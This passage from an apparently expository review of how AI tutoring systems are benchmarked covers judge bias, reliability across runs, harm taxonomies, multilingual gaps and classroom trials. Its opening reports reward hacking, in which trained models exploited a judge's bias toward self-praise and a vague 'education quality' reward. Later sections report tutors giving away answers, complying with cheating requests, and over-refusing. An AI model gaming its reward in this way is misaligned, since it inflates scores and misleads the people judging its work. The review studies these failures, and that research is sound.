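- the researchers trained each version only once.

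Training can also exploit a judge's bias toward certain wording. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers gave a judge a known bias, such as favouring replies that praise themselves, and trained models on its rubric scores. The biased score kept rising while the score without the bias fell or levelled off. This did not happen with every bias, perhaps because the models rarely produced some of the favoured features by chance. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025), which presents a tutor for groups of medical students, reports that a model exploited a general reward for "education quality". The researchers replaced it with separate scores for guiding questions, group coordination and dialogue structure, and added a veto for unsafe content, so that good teaching style could not make up for a factual error.

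Rewarding results instead of wording also misses parts of teaching. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) describes tutors trained with a reward for how much a simulated student improved. The largest did better than every other tutor tested on the TutorMoments benchmark under the plain prompt, but the reward gave the tutors no reason to encourage the student or build rapport.

### EduBench's small model

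Xu and colleagues used EduBench to train a model as well as to test models. They chose the best-scoring model in each scenario, had it write answers, and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on about 17,000 of those answers. DeepSeek V3 then judged the trained model on the benchmark's twelve criteria.

| Model | Sound reasoning | Subject knowledge | Basic facts | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
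| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 8.42 | 9.12 | 9.27 | 8.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 9.26 | 8.95 | 9.26 | 8.75 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.76 | 9.27 | 9.57 | 8.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 8.85 | 9.45 | 9.51 | 8.93 |

The small model scored higher on sound reasoning than every larger model, including the much larger DeepSeek R1, which was built for reasoning. Its marks rose on all twelve criteria except subject knowledge and basic facts, and it ranked last of the six models on subject knowledge. It may have learned to set out its steps like a stronger model without knowing more, or it may have learned to reason more carefully about material it already knew, and the judge's marks aren't enough to tell which.

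No person marked the trained model's replies. The human annotator gave the untrained version 5.90 for sound reasoning, while the judge gave it 8.42, so the judge's marks on this criterion are a poor basis for ranking a small model above large ones. Judges and models may both prefer polished wording, since ten models on ELBench often made the same mistake of choosing softer or longer replies. Having the annotator mark the trained model's 198 replies would have cost about $440 at the rate Xu and colleagues paid, and checking its final answers on the problem-solving questions against a key would have cost less.

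Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TACT*, labelled tutors' replies in English conversation lessons by purpose, such as giving a hint or flagging an error, whatever the wording. They then trained a small 4B model to choose suitable moves and tested it on 78 real tutoring situations, where it scored 20.3 percentage points higher than before training. Because the benchmark was designed around the same scheme as the training, they also had 50 learners rate the model and other tutors without knowing which was which. The model received the highest average rating, 5.54 out of 7. However, learners may also give higher ratings for a pleasant manner, and the students studied by Coyne and colleagues liked weak comments almost as often as good ones.

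## Checking reliability under classroom conditions

Most benchmark scores are averages over single replies, but students have whole conversations with a tutor. Suppose a tutor's replies are right 95% of the time and a student gets 20 of them. If each reply is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Almost two students in three would get at least one wrong reply. For 90% of students to get no wrong replies, the tutor would have to answer correctly about 99.5% of the time.

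### When errors cluster

Real errors are seldom independent. A tutor that misreads the problem at the start may get every later reply wrong. Each of the four tutors below gets 95% of its replies right, which averages one error per 20-reply conversation, but their errors are distributed differently.

| How the errors fall | Conversations with no error | Errors in each affected conversation |
|---|---|---|
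| One in every conversation, such as a wrong closing summary | 0% | 1 |
| Independently | 36% | 1.6 |
| 99% right on half the topics, 91% on the rest | 48% | 1.9 |
| Every reply wrong in one conversation out of 20 | 95% | 20 |

When a tutor's errors are clustered, most students are unaffected, but a few get a tutor that is useless or worse. These four tutors have the same average, so a benchmark builder has to score whole conversations to tell them apart.

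The same error can also affect many students in a class, because they all use the same model. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared a model's feedback with that of teaching assistants. The assistants' quality varied substantially, while the model's stayed steady and matched or beat the average assistant's. That steadiness helps most students. But if the model consistently fails to catch a mistake such as 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, every student who makes it will get poor feedback, whereas several human tutors would probably not all miss it.

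### Repeated runs and reworded questions

Builders can measure consistency by running each item several times and in several wordings. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, did both with 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 families of four, each an original and three close variants, and each model answered every question six times. If *c* of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

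C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Multiplying this across the four questions gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

Suppose a tutor is given four versions of the message about 2/5, six times each, and identifies the mistake in 6, 6, 6 and 5 of the runs. It is right in 23 of 24 replies, or 96%, but its strict score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%.

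The last column below shows what the strict score would be if all 16 tries were independent.

| Model | Single try | All 16 right | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. The drop is much smaller than it would be if errors were independent across tries, because models tend to fail the same questions repeatedly. About half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right in six runs, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. A teacher who tries a tutor once before a lesson will catch the first kind of failure but can easily miss the second.

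Failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three. A builder who tests only one wording could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate a model.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and none of the questions involve teaching, so these rates don't predict how often an AI tutor will fail in class. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on families of text questions but 64% to 89% on families with images, which is probably still relevant to schools because many students send photos of their work.

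Average accuracy can also stay about the same while individual answers change, because the changes cancel out. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded factual and mathematical questions without changing their meaning and gave them to 13 models. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but in the worst cases the answers to more than 23% of questions switched between right and wrong depending on the wording.

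### Harms that appear over a conversation

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested tutors for 11 kinds of harm to learning, divided into 48 narrower risks. Four concern the student's thinking: doing the work for the student (cognitive), encouraging claims without reasons (epistemic), discouraging self-checking (metacognitive) and closing off alternatives (reflective). Others are false content (informational), lost motivation, help at the wrong level, drift from the lesson's goal, support for shortcuts, and unclear authorship of the work. The last kind, pedagogical relationship, covers students trusting the tutor too much, depending on it or becoming emotionally attached to it.

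The benchmark has 3,135 single exchanges and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The student's messages push the tutor towards a particular harm, so the results are failure rates under pressure rather than estimates of everyday behaviour. Three judges vote on whether the harm occurred.

Failures in the pedagogical relationship category rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in conversations, the largest change in any category. Averaged over all 11, the failure rate rose 6 points in physics and chemistry and 11 points in mathematics. Informational harm fell from 60.5% to 11.9%. The table gives averages for the ten open-weight models, calculated from the published rates, with single exchanges first and conversations second.

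| Kind of harm | Physics | Chemistry | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical relationship | 20% → 75% | 21% → 78% | 15% → 82% |
| Metacognitive | 76% → 88% | 78% → 89% | 75% → 93% |
| Epistemic | 72% → 78% | 70% → 82% | 68% → 26% |
| Informational | 73% → 12% | 74% → 14% | 34% → 11% |

Mathematics tutors were the worst at encouraging self-checking over a conversation but by far the best at giving reasons. A school that tested a tutor only in mathematics would be misled about how it handles chemistry.

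Part of the jump from 17.7% to 77.8% may come from how failures are counted. The published rates are consistent with one verdict per conversation, and a conversation gives the tutor more chances to fail than a single exchange. If each reply failed independently 17.7% of the time, between 62% and 79% of conversations with five to eight replies would contain a failure. Counting cannot fully explain the results, because the same calculation would put metacognitive harm above 99%. The single exchanges and the conversations also use different items, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of length.

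A model that did well on single exchanges could still do badly in conversations. In single physics exchanges, GPT-5-mini, the only closed model, had the lowest harm rate of all 11 models in nine of the 11 categories. In physics conversations, its harm rate was above 67% in ten of the 11 categories. The other models are mostly from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

*TutorCaseBench* reports consistent results for conversations of four and eight turns and its usual six, which is some evidence that length does not affect results. However, the earlier tutor turns were already written, so the tested model never had to continue a conversation in which it had made mistakes.

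A builder can avoid choosing a length in advance by recording when a tutor first fails. In *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment*, Shao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran conversations of up to 16 turns and stopped each one when the tutor gave up guiding the student, for example by revealing the answer. A small model they had trained to resist this still failed in 32% of conversations, on average after the ninth turn. A six-turn test would have missed many of those failures. The researchers also count conversations in which the tutor is too defensive, since a tutor that refused all help would otherwise get a perfect score.

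Some failures would take weeks to appear. LongTutor, a benchmark that *RegulaTutor* (2026) uses, gives the tutor each learner's history of 199 records and tests whether it finds the relevant evidence, diagnoses the difficulty and teaches accordingly.

### Keeping to a teacher's role

A tutor can be factually right and still behave in ways that schools wouldn't accept from a teacher. *EduGuardBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 2,636 questions based on EduBench's five student scenarios. Each question describes a student's request and lists possible replies, and the model selects all the suitable ones. The unsuitable replies show incompetence, offensiveness or indolence, three categories from research on what college students dislike in their teachers. A model gets 1 point for choosing exactly the right set, 0.5 for choosing only suitable replies but missing some,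 and 0 for including any unsuitable one.

The 14 models' average scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.77. Incompetence was the most common fault, well ahead of rudeness or laziness. Models did worst on emotional support, where 44.7% of answers included a bad reply, and best on personalised learning support (24.4%). Models that reason before answering chose bad replies less often than the others (22.7% against 30.5%) but missed good ones more often.

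These scores measure whether a model recognises professional behaviour, but not whether it maintains that behaviour in conversation, which the test doesn't include. They also don't measure how much answers vary between runs, because each model ran at a setting that makes its answers nearly identical every time.

A second part of the benchmark has 801 requests for improper help, including help with cheating. Five models complied with more than 70% of them, eight with 40% to 70%, and only Claude 3.7 with less than 40%. DeepSeek-V3 complied most often, although it had the highest role score among the models that do not reason first. ELBench also found that safety and teaching scores can diverge. GLM-Z1-9B behaved most consistently across the different kinds of request, but it complied with 79% of the requests.

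### The same tutor in another language

*Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in English, Hindi, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu, Ukrainian and Czech. The tasks were identifying a misconception from four options, choosing feedback, grading translations, and tutoring a weaker model that played a student. Excluding translation grading, the average score was 70.9% in English, 67.8% in Ukrainian, 55.3% in Czech and 49.7% in Telugu.

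The tutoring score combines *s*, the share of conversations in which the student reached the answer, and *a*, the share in which the student did so before the tutor revealed it.

score = 2sa / (s + a)

| Model | Task | English | Czech | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Misconceptions | 97.6% | 96.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | Tutoring | 94.7% | 43.8% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Misconceptions | 94.0% | 92.3% | 86.9% |
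| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Tutoring | 93.0% | 70.2% | 58.9% |
| Mistral Large | Misconceptions | 95.0% | 94.5% | 89.7% |
| Mistral Large | Tutoring | 82.0% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o's score for identifying misconceptions barely fell in Czech, but its tutoring score fell by more than half, so a school that checked only the first task would have missed the larger drop. When Mistral tutored in Czech, students reached the answer in 52.5% of conversations, but in nearly all of those Mistral had already revealed it.

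Some of the loss may come from the test rather than the tutor, because Gupta and colleagues translated most of the material by machine and the model playing the student may also be weak in Czech or Telugu. Comparisons between tutors in the same language are safer, and they also show large differences. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gaps. The advice to test a model in the language and on the task a school wants it for still holds.

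### Drifting away from the learner's level

Language teachers often ask a chatbot to stay at a learner's level on the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. In *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025) tested how long models keep following such an instruction. They had four small models tutor at A1, B1 or C1, with the same model also playing the student, and generated 30 nine-turn conversations for each combination of model and level, 360 in total.

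At first, the tutors' messages were harder at higher levels, as intended. As the conversations went on, the messages generally became longer and harder to read at every level, and the differences between levels shrank. A beginner would have faced harder Spanish near the end of a lesson than at the start. An average over the whole conversation would hide this, so a benchmark should report the difficulty of the tutor's messages turn by turn.

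The evidence is limited. Readability formulas are unreliable on short messages, and the simulated student's language may have drifted and caused the tutor's to drift too. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan tried only one set of prompts.

Later work tries to correct the level during the conversation. *Retcon* (2026) has the model follow level instructions placed in parentheses within the chat. *Towards Reducing Foreign Language Anxiety Using Level-Appropriate Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a classifier rates each sentence of the tutor's replies. A sentence at or below the target level counts 1, a sentence one level above counts 0.5, and a sentence two levels above counts 0. A reply with two sentences at the target, one a level above and one two levels above gets (2 + 0.5)/4, or 0.63. When the score is too low, another model explains how to simplify the reply.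 A benchmark could use the same score to measure drift, if people first confirmed that the classifier works on chatbot text.

### What a benchmark should publish

A school can judge reliability only if the benchmark publishes more than an average.

**Spread across runs** covers the number of runs, the share of items that a model gets right every time, and the share of whole conversations without a serious error. The number of conversations also matters, because a tutor with no serious failure in 30 conversations could still have a true failure rate of almost 10%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a builder would need about 300 conversations without a serious failure.

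Results should be available by language, subject and school stage. Grading results should also be available by student group, because graders can mark some groups more harshly than others. The lowest subgroup result should be reported with its sample size. If a model's true pass rate is 90% in each of ten languages and it is tested on 50 items per language, its lowest language score will typically be about 83% by chance alone.

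A false statement, a revealed answer and an unnecessary refusal call for different precautions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the easy, harmless questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, which lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also covers how severe failures are and whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt in 39% of the failures they examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not check how often the models expressed doubt in correct answers, so students cannot yet treat doubt as a warning.

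**Model version and settings.** Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right in 49.7% of families, compared with 73.7% for version 5.2. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% at its highest reasoning setting and 35.3% at its lowest, the setting a cheap classroom product might well use. Versions can also change without the school doing anything. Before the final tests in *Humanity's First Exam*, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A school still requesting the old model by name would have been using one its benchmark had never tested.

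## Comparing scores with what students learn

Even a benchmark that publishes all of this describes only the tutor. To find out whether students learn from the tutor, researchers have to measure a *learning gain*, which is how much real students improve on a test they take without the model's help. They have done this for few AI tutors, and mostly in studies separate from those that score models on benchmarks.

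### The evidence ladder

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a review of work up to August 2026, places 88 studies of AI tutoring on a five-level ladder. A study's level depends on the strongest claim about learners that its evidence directly supports. The examples below use the child who wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5.

| Level | Evidence | Example | Studies that stop here | Studies that get at least this far |
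|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | A component or a reply works | A program recognises the mistake behind 2/5 | 12 | 88 (100%) |
| E2 | Rated teaching quality | Teachers rate the tutor's hint as good | 49 | 76 (86.4%) |
| E3 | What happens next in the task | The child corrects 2/5 to 5/6 during the chat | 17 | 27 (30.7%) |
| E4 | Learning gains of real students | The child improves on a test of fraction sums | 9 | 10 (11.4%) |
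| E5 | Transfer or delayed retention | The child can still add fractions weeks later, or can use the method on a new kind of problem | 1 | 1 (1.1%) |

MathTutorBench, MRBench and the BEA 2025 competition are all at E2, because they score what the tutor writes.

The researchers warn against reading the percentages as failure rates, because many of the 88 studies built a judge or a simulated student and never claimed that anyone learned anything. Of the 62 studies of tutors with an explicit teaching strategy, 10 (16.1%) measured human learning. Those 10 make up 29.4% of the 34 that reported any later result for the learner or the task. The ladder ranks claims, not the quality of the research, so a study at E2 can be better run than one at E4.

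The count of ten is probably a little low. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) summarises three school trials that are not among the 88: trials of GPT-4, a WhatsApp tutor in Ghana, and Google's LearnLM in England. Adding them would give 13 studies out of 91, or 14%, which is still a small share.

### What trials compare the tutor with

A trial's result depends heavily on what the tool is compared with. Kestin and colleagues (2025) had Harvard undergraduates take two physics lessons in random order, one in a well-designed active-learning class and one with an AI tutor built for the course. According to Oreopoulos and Low, students gained about twice as much from the AI lesson on a test immediately afterwards. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes the experiment as small and adds that the students used the tutor in their dorms. The comparison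 was demanding because the class was good. But the result is weak evidence about the underlying model, because the tutor was built for that course, and about what students would remember a month later, because the test was immediate.

The review describes a five-month trial by Chung and colleagues (2026) in which high-school students practised with an AI tutor. For some students, a program adjusted the difficulty of the next problem to how they were doing, while the others followed a fixed sequence. The students with adjusted problems did better on a final exam taken without the tutor. Because the trial varied the order of practice, it supports adaptive sequencing but does not show how much the tutor's replies helped. A benchmark of single replies would not have measured the sequencing that improved the exam results.

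Oreopoulos and Low ran what they believe is the largest and longest experiment on AI tutoring in public schools, covering 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The students were below grade level in mathematics and already attended a daily remedial session, where the tool replaced the usual content. The other grades kept their usual mix of small-group teaching, worksheets and practice software without an AI tutor.

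Students in the chosen grades gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 *standard deviations* over a school year. The standard deviation measures how spread out students' scores are, and a gain of 0.07 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. In the second year, the estimated gain from a full year of active participation was 0.14. Human tutoring programmes average about 0.3, but cost much more than the $15 per student per year that Oreopoulos and Low estimate for this one.

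The gains were close to what Khan Academy practice achieves without an AI tutor, so Oreopoulos and Low think most of the effect came from the extra practice. Records from the second year support this. Although 96% of students tried Khanmigo, the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial could not isolate the tutor's own effect because it had no third group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

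Tutoring benchmarks don't measure whether students ask for help, because every item begins with a student who has written something. If the typical student asks for help in about one in six sessions where they make a mistake, even a model that gives much better help can do little to raise the whole group's results. Getting students to ask slightly more often could matter more than greatly improving the replies.

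*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on Goblins, a mathematics tutor that 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona could talk to aloud. The half who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less or not at all. However, students were not randomly assigned to use it more, and keener students might have done better anyway.

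### When students work without the tutor

Students can do better while they have an AI tutor and worse once they no longer have it. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. Both versions used the same model, so a single benchmark score for GPT-4 could not have predicted both results. The benchmark has to test the tutor as students will use it, including its instructions.

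*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across the research on schools. Of more than 800 papers collected by October 2025, only 20 gave strong causal evidence. Those studies found clear gains in mathematics practice, programming and writing while students had the tool, and mixed effects when they worked without it. None of the 20 tested students in American schools, a gap that the Tennessee trial has since started to fill.

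Barshay also reports a similar result from the University of Maryland, where 15 classes had an AI assistant and 15 did not. Professors were randomly assigned to one group or the other, and the assistant reduced students' engagement and hurt their grades.

Gains can also fade over time. The one study at E5, by Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026), randomised which students had an AI tutor and which had to use it after a mistake, in the same Tennessee district as the larger trial. The tutor improved accuracy on the next question, but its effect on a short test one week later was small and imprecise. A benchmark that scored the tutor on next-question accuracy would have made it look better than the later test did.

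The LearnLM trial measured transfer instead. SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes* describes 165 students aged 13 to 15 who were randomly assigned help from LearnLM, a human tutor or pre-written hints in each session. Students succeeded on later, harder topics 66% of the time after LearnLM, 61% after a human tutor and 56% after the hints. Human tutors checked LearnLM's messages before they went out and approved 76.4% of them with little or no editing. The result therefore applies to a supervised model, and an unsupervised one would have sent the other 23.6% as written.

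Studies that test students while they still have help belong lower on the ladder. *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (Ennion, 2025) describes one at an English sixth-form college, where students worked on hard mathematics questions with a human teacher, a simplified Khanmigo or a web search. A Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), gives the results. Students with the teacher solved the most problems, and after the second round those with the AI tutor reported more effort than those with the teacher. Afterwards, 5.8% of the teacher's group felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of the AI group and 32% of the web group. These results are useful, but they are E3 evidence because students had help while solving the problems and took no later test without it.

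News reports often use the word "effective" for quite different levels of evidence. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (1 December 2026) summarises a study in which AI teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) highlights one tool's trouble giving good feedback. Poor feedback is a finding about teaching quality, which is E2 evidence. The conclusion about effectiveness is E4 evidence only if it came from students' test results, so a school should check that it did before citing the study as evidence about learning.

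### When teachers use the model

Ratings of lesson materials can also miss effects on students. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports on a trial with 193 teachers and over 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Researchers gave some teachers, chosen at random, a ChatGPT-based assistant customised to the national curriculum, and the others taught as usual. Over ten weeks, the teachers who had it used it mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

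Students whose teachers had the assistant found their classes less enjoyable, interesting and important, although the drop in motivation was modest. Average achievement on external exams did not change, but achievement and confidence both fell in the classes of teachers whose students had lower marks before the trial.

By contrast, Fesler and colleagues report that teachers who prepared lessons with AI saved time without lowering lesson quality. Both findings can be true. Alp Sungu, who led the Turkish study, suspects that stronger teachers revise what the model writes and weaker ones use it as it is. If so, the same lesson plan, with the same rating, would lead to different results depending on the teacher. But the researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials, so this is a guess. Teachers in the comparison group could also use other AI tools, so the trial measured the effect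 of this assistant, not of AI in general.

SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* similarly concludes that the effect of tutoring software depends as much on how teachers or parents incorporate it as on its quality.

### Simulated students

Trials are slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model play the student and measure its improvement. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TeachBench*, do this with questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance exam:

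1. The student, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, answers the exam questions.
2. The tested model teaches it the topics behind each question in a conversation of up to 30 turns. It never sees the questions, so it cannot give away the answers.
3. The student answers the questions again with the conversation still in view.

The score is the rise in the student's accuracy. Li and colleagues ran three conversations per teacher and had the student answer 64 times after each, which reduces random variation. On the 166 mathematics questions, the best teacher, Qwen3-235B, raised accuracy by 7.63 percentage points.

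Much of that gain did not come from teaching. Listing the relevant topics in the student's instructions, with no conversation, raised accuracy by 4.37 points, so the teacher added only 3.26 points, or about five questions out of 166. Li and colleagues also measured how often the student got a question right at least once in up to 64 attempts, and teaching raised that rate much less than it raised accuracy. They interpret good teaching as helping the student use ability it already has, which a child who has never learned about common denominators would lack.

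The student model also takes the second test with the conversation still in view. The model does not change, so without the conversation it would answer as it did before. TeachBench can therefore compare how useful different explanations are to a cooperative reader, but it cannot measure retention.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* lists several ways in which a simulated student can flatter a tutor. These three matter most for benchmarks.

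| Hazard | What goes wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Feigned confusion | The student acts out a mistake and drops it after almost any reply | Compare how long mistakes last with real students |
| Leaked answers | The student already knows the answer, or has it in its instructions | Keep answers out of the instructions, and test whether the student's errors fit its supposed ability |
| Shared biases | Related models play the student and judge the tutor, so both favour the same wording | Use different model families, then check with people |

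Lee and colleagues' simulated student may have feigned confusion, since it recovered about as often after a wrong diagnosis as after a right one. TeachBench avoids a biased judge by using an answer key. But its student and its best teacher are both Qwen models, and a teacher's explanations may be especially easy for a related model to use. Repeating the test with a student from another model family would show whether the ranking holds. Li and colleagues also instruct the student to cooperate, whereas the university students who used ordinary chatbots ignored their guidance about as often as they followed it.

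A simulation of students that works for one purpose may not work for another. Simulated classes predicted the difficulty of school mathematics questions fairly well, but that requires only realistic answers. A test of tutoring also requires simulated students to react realistically to hints, and benchmark builders should report evidence that the students do so next to the tutor's score.

### Whether benchmark scores predict learning

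None of the trials above compares several models' benchmark scores with how much students learned from each, and *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* does not report a study that does, so the available evidence is indirect.

LearnLM has been tested on benchmarks and in a school trial, though not necessarily in the same version. On MathTutorBench, one version had the same win rate as Llama-3.2-3B, a much weaker problem solver. If the win rate predicted learning, students should learn about as much from either model. Many teachers would doubt that, and a trial comparing the two would be a good test of the benchmark.

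Khan Academy collects data that could help. When it tried to make Khanmigo's calculation checks faster, it monitored both the quality of students' engagement and whether they got the next item right. If it published the changes in both measures from several dozen such tests, outsiders could see how well a change in rated quality predicts a change in correct answers. Getting the next item right is only E3 evidence, though, and the one-week test in Tennessee shows why that may not be enough.

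Even the step from a score to expert opinion can fail, as with the adaptivity index that was unrelated to educators' ratings.

### A study that could answer the question

Researchers would need to give students different tutors at random and then see whether the tutors with higher benchmark scores taught them more. The main steps would be:

1. Choose tutors that range from weak to strong, fix their versions and instructions, and record their benchmark scores before any student uses them.
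2. Assign students to tutors at random, with the same lessons, time and screen for everyone, and include a group that practises without a tutor.
3. Several weeks later, give everyone a test of new problems without any help.
4. Calculate each tutor's average learning gain and its correlation with the benchmark score.

The number of tutors matters as much as the number of students, because each tutor supplies only one point for the correlation. The usual 95% interval for a correlation *r* across *n* tutors comes from converting it to

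z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

then adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting both ends back. Suppose a study finds r = 0.8 with five tutors. Then z = ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.10 and the margin is 1.96/√2 ≈ 1.39, so z lies between −0.29 and 2.48. Converted back, the correlation lies anywhere between −0.28 and 0.99.

The last column of the table shows, for each interval, how often a school would get the better teacher by comparing two tutors and picking the one with the higher benchmark score. For normally distributed scores and gains, this probability is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

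| Tutors in the study | 95% interval if r = 0.8 | Chance that the higher-scoring tutor teaches better |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 | 41% to 95% |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 | 61% to 90% |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 | 69% to 87% |
| 40 | 0.65 to 0.89 | 73% to 85% |

With five tutors, even this strong result could come from a benchmark that does worse than chance at predicting which of two tutors students will learn more from. Adding several versions of one model would not help much, because they are likely to have similar scores and similar effects on learning.

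Each tutor also needs many students, because errors in the measured gains hide part of the relationship. The whole Khanmigo programme moved scores by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, so suppose that the true gains from different tutors typically differ by 0.05. Suppose also that students' earlier test scores correlate at 0.7 with their later ones, which leaves about half of the variation (0.51) unexplained. With *m* students per tutor, the correlation that researchers would expect to observe is

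observed r ≈ true r × √(0.05² / (0.05² + 0.51/m))

A true correlation of 0.8 would be measured as about 0.56 with 200 students per tutor and 0.73 with 1,000. Testing twenty tutors with 1,000 students each would take 20,000 students, more than three times as many as Goblins had in Arizona.

Researchers could use fewer students by giving each one a different tutor for each topic and testing every topic later. Students in Kestin and colleagues' study took one lesson with an AI tutor and one in class, and researchers in the LearnLM trial chose the type of help anew for each session. If 4,000 students each studied five topics with a different tutor for each, 20 tutors could each teach 1,000 student-topic pairs. But the topic tests would be shorter and so less precise, and students might carry habits from one tutor to the next, such as asking for the answer.

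The researchers would also have difficulty keeping the tutors unchanged for long enough. In January 2026, during the second year of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that it opened by default. Developers also retire models, so the researchers would need a guarantee that every version will stay available until the teaching ends.

A cheaper first step would be to score the conversations from finished trials with the existing rubrics and check whether students whose tutors got higher scores did better on the final test. Researchers would have to compare randomly assigned groups. Within a group, students who explain their thinking probably get better replies and would also learn more with any tutor, which would make the rubric seem to predict learning better than it does.
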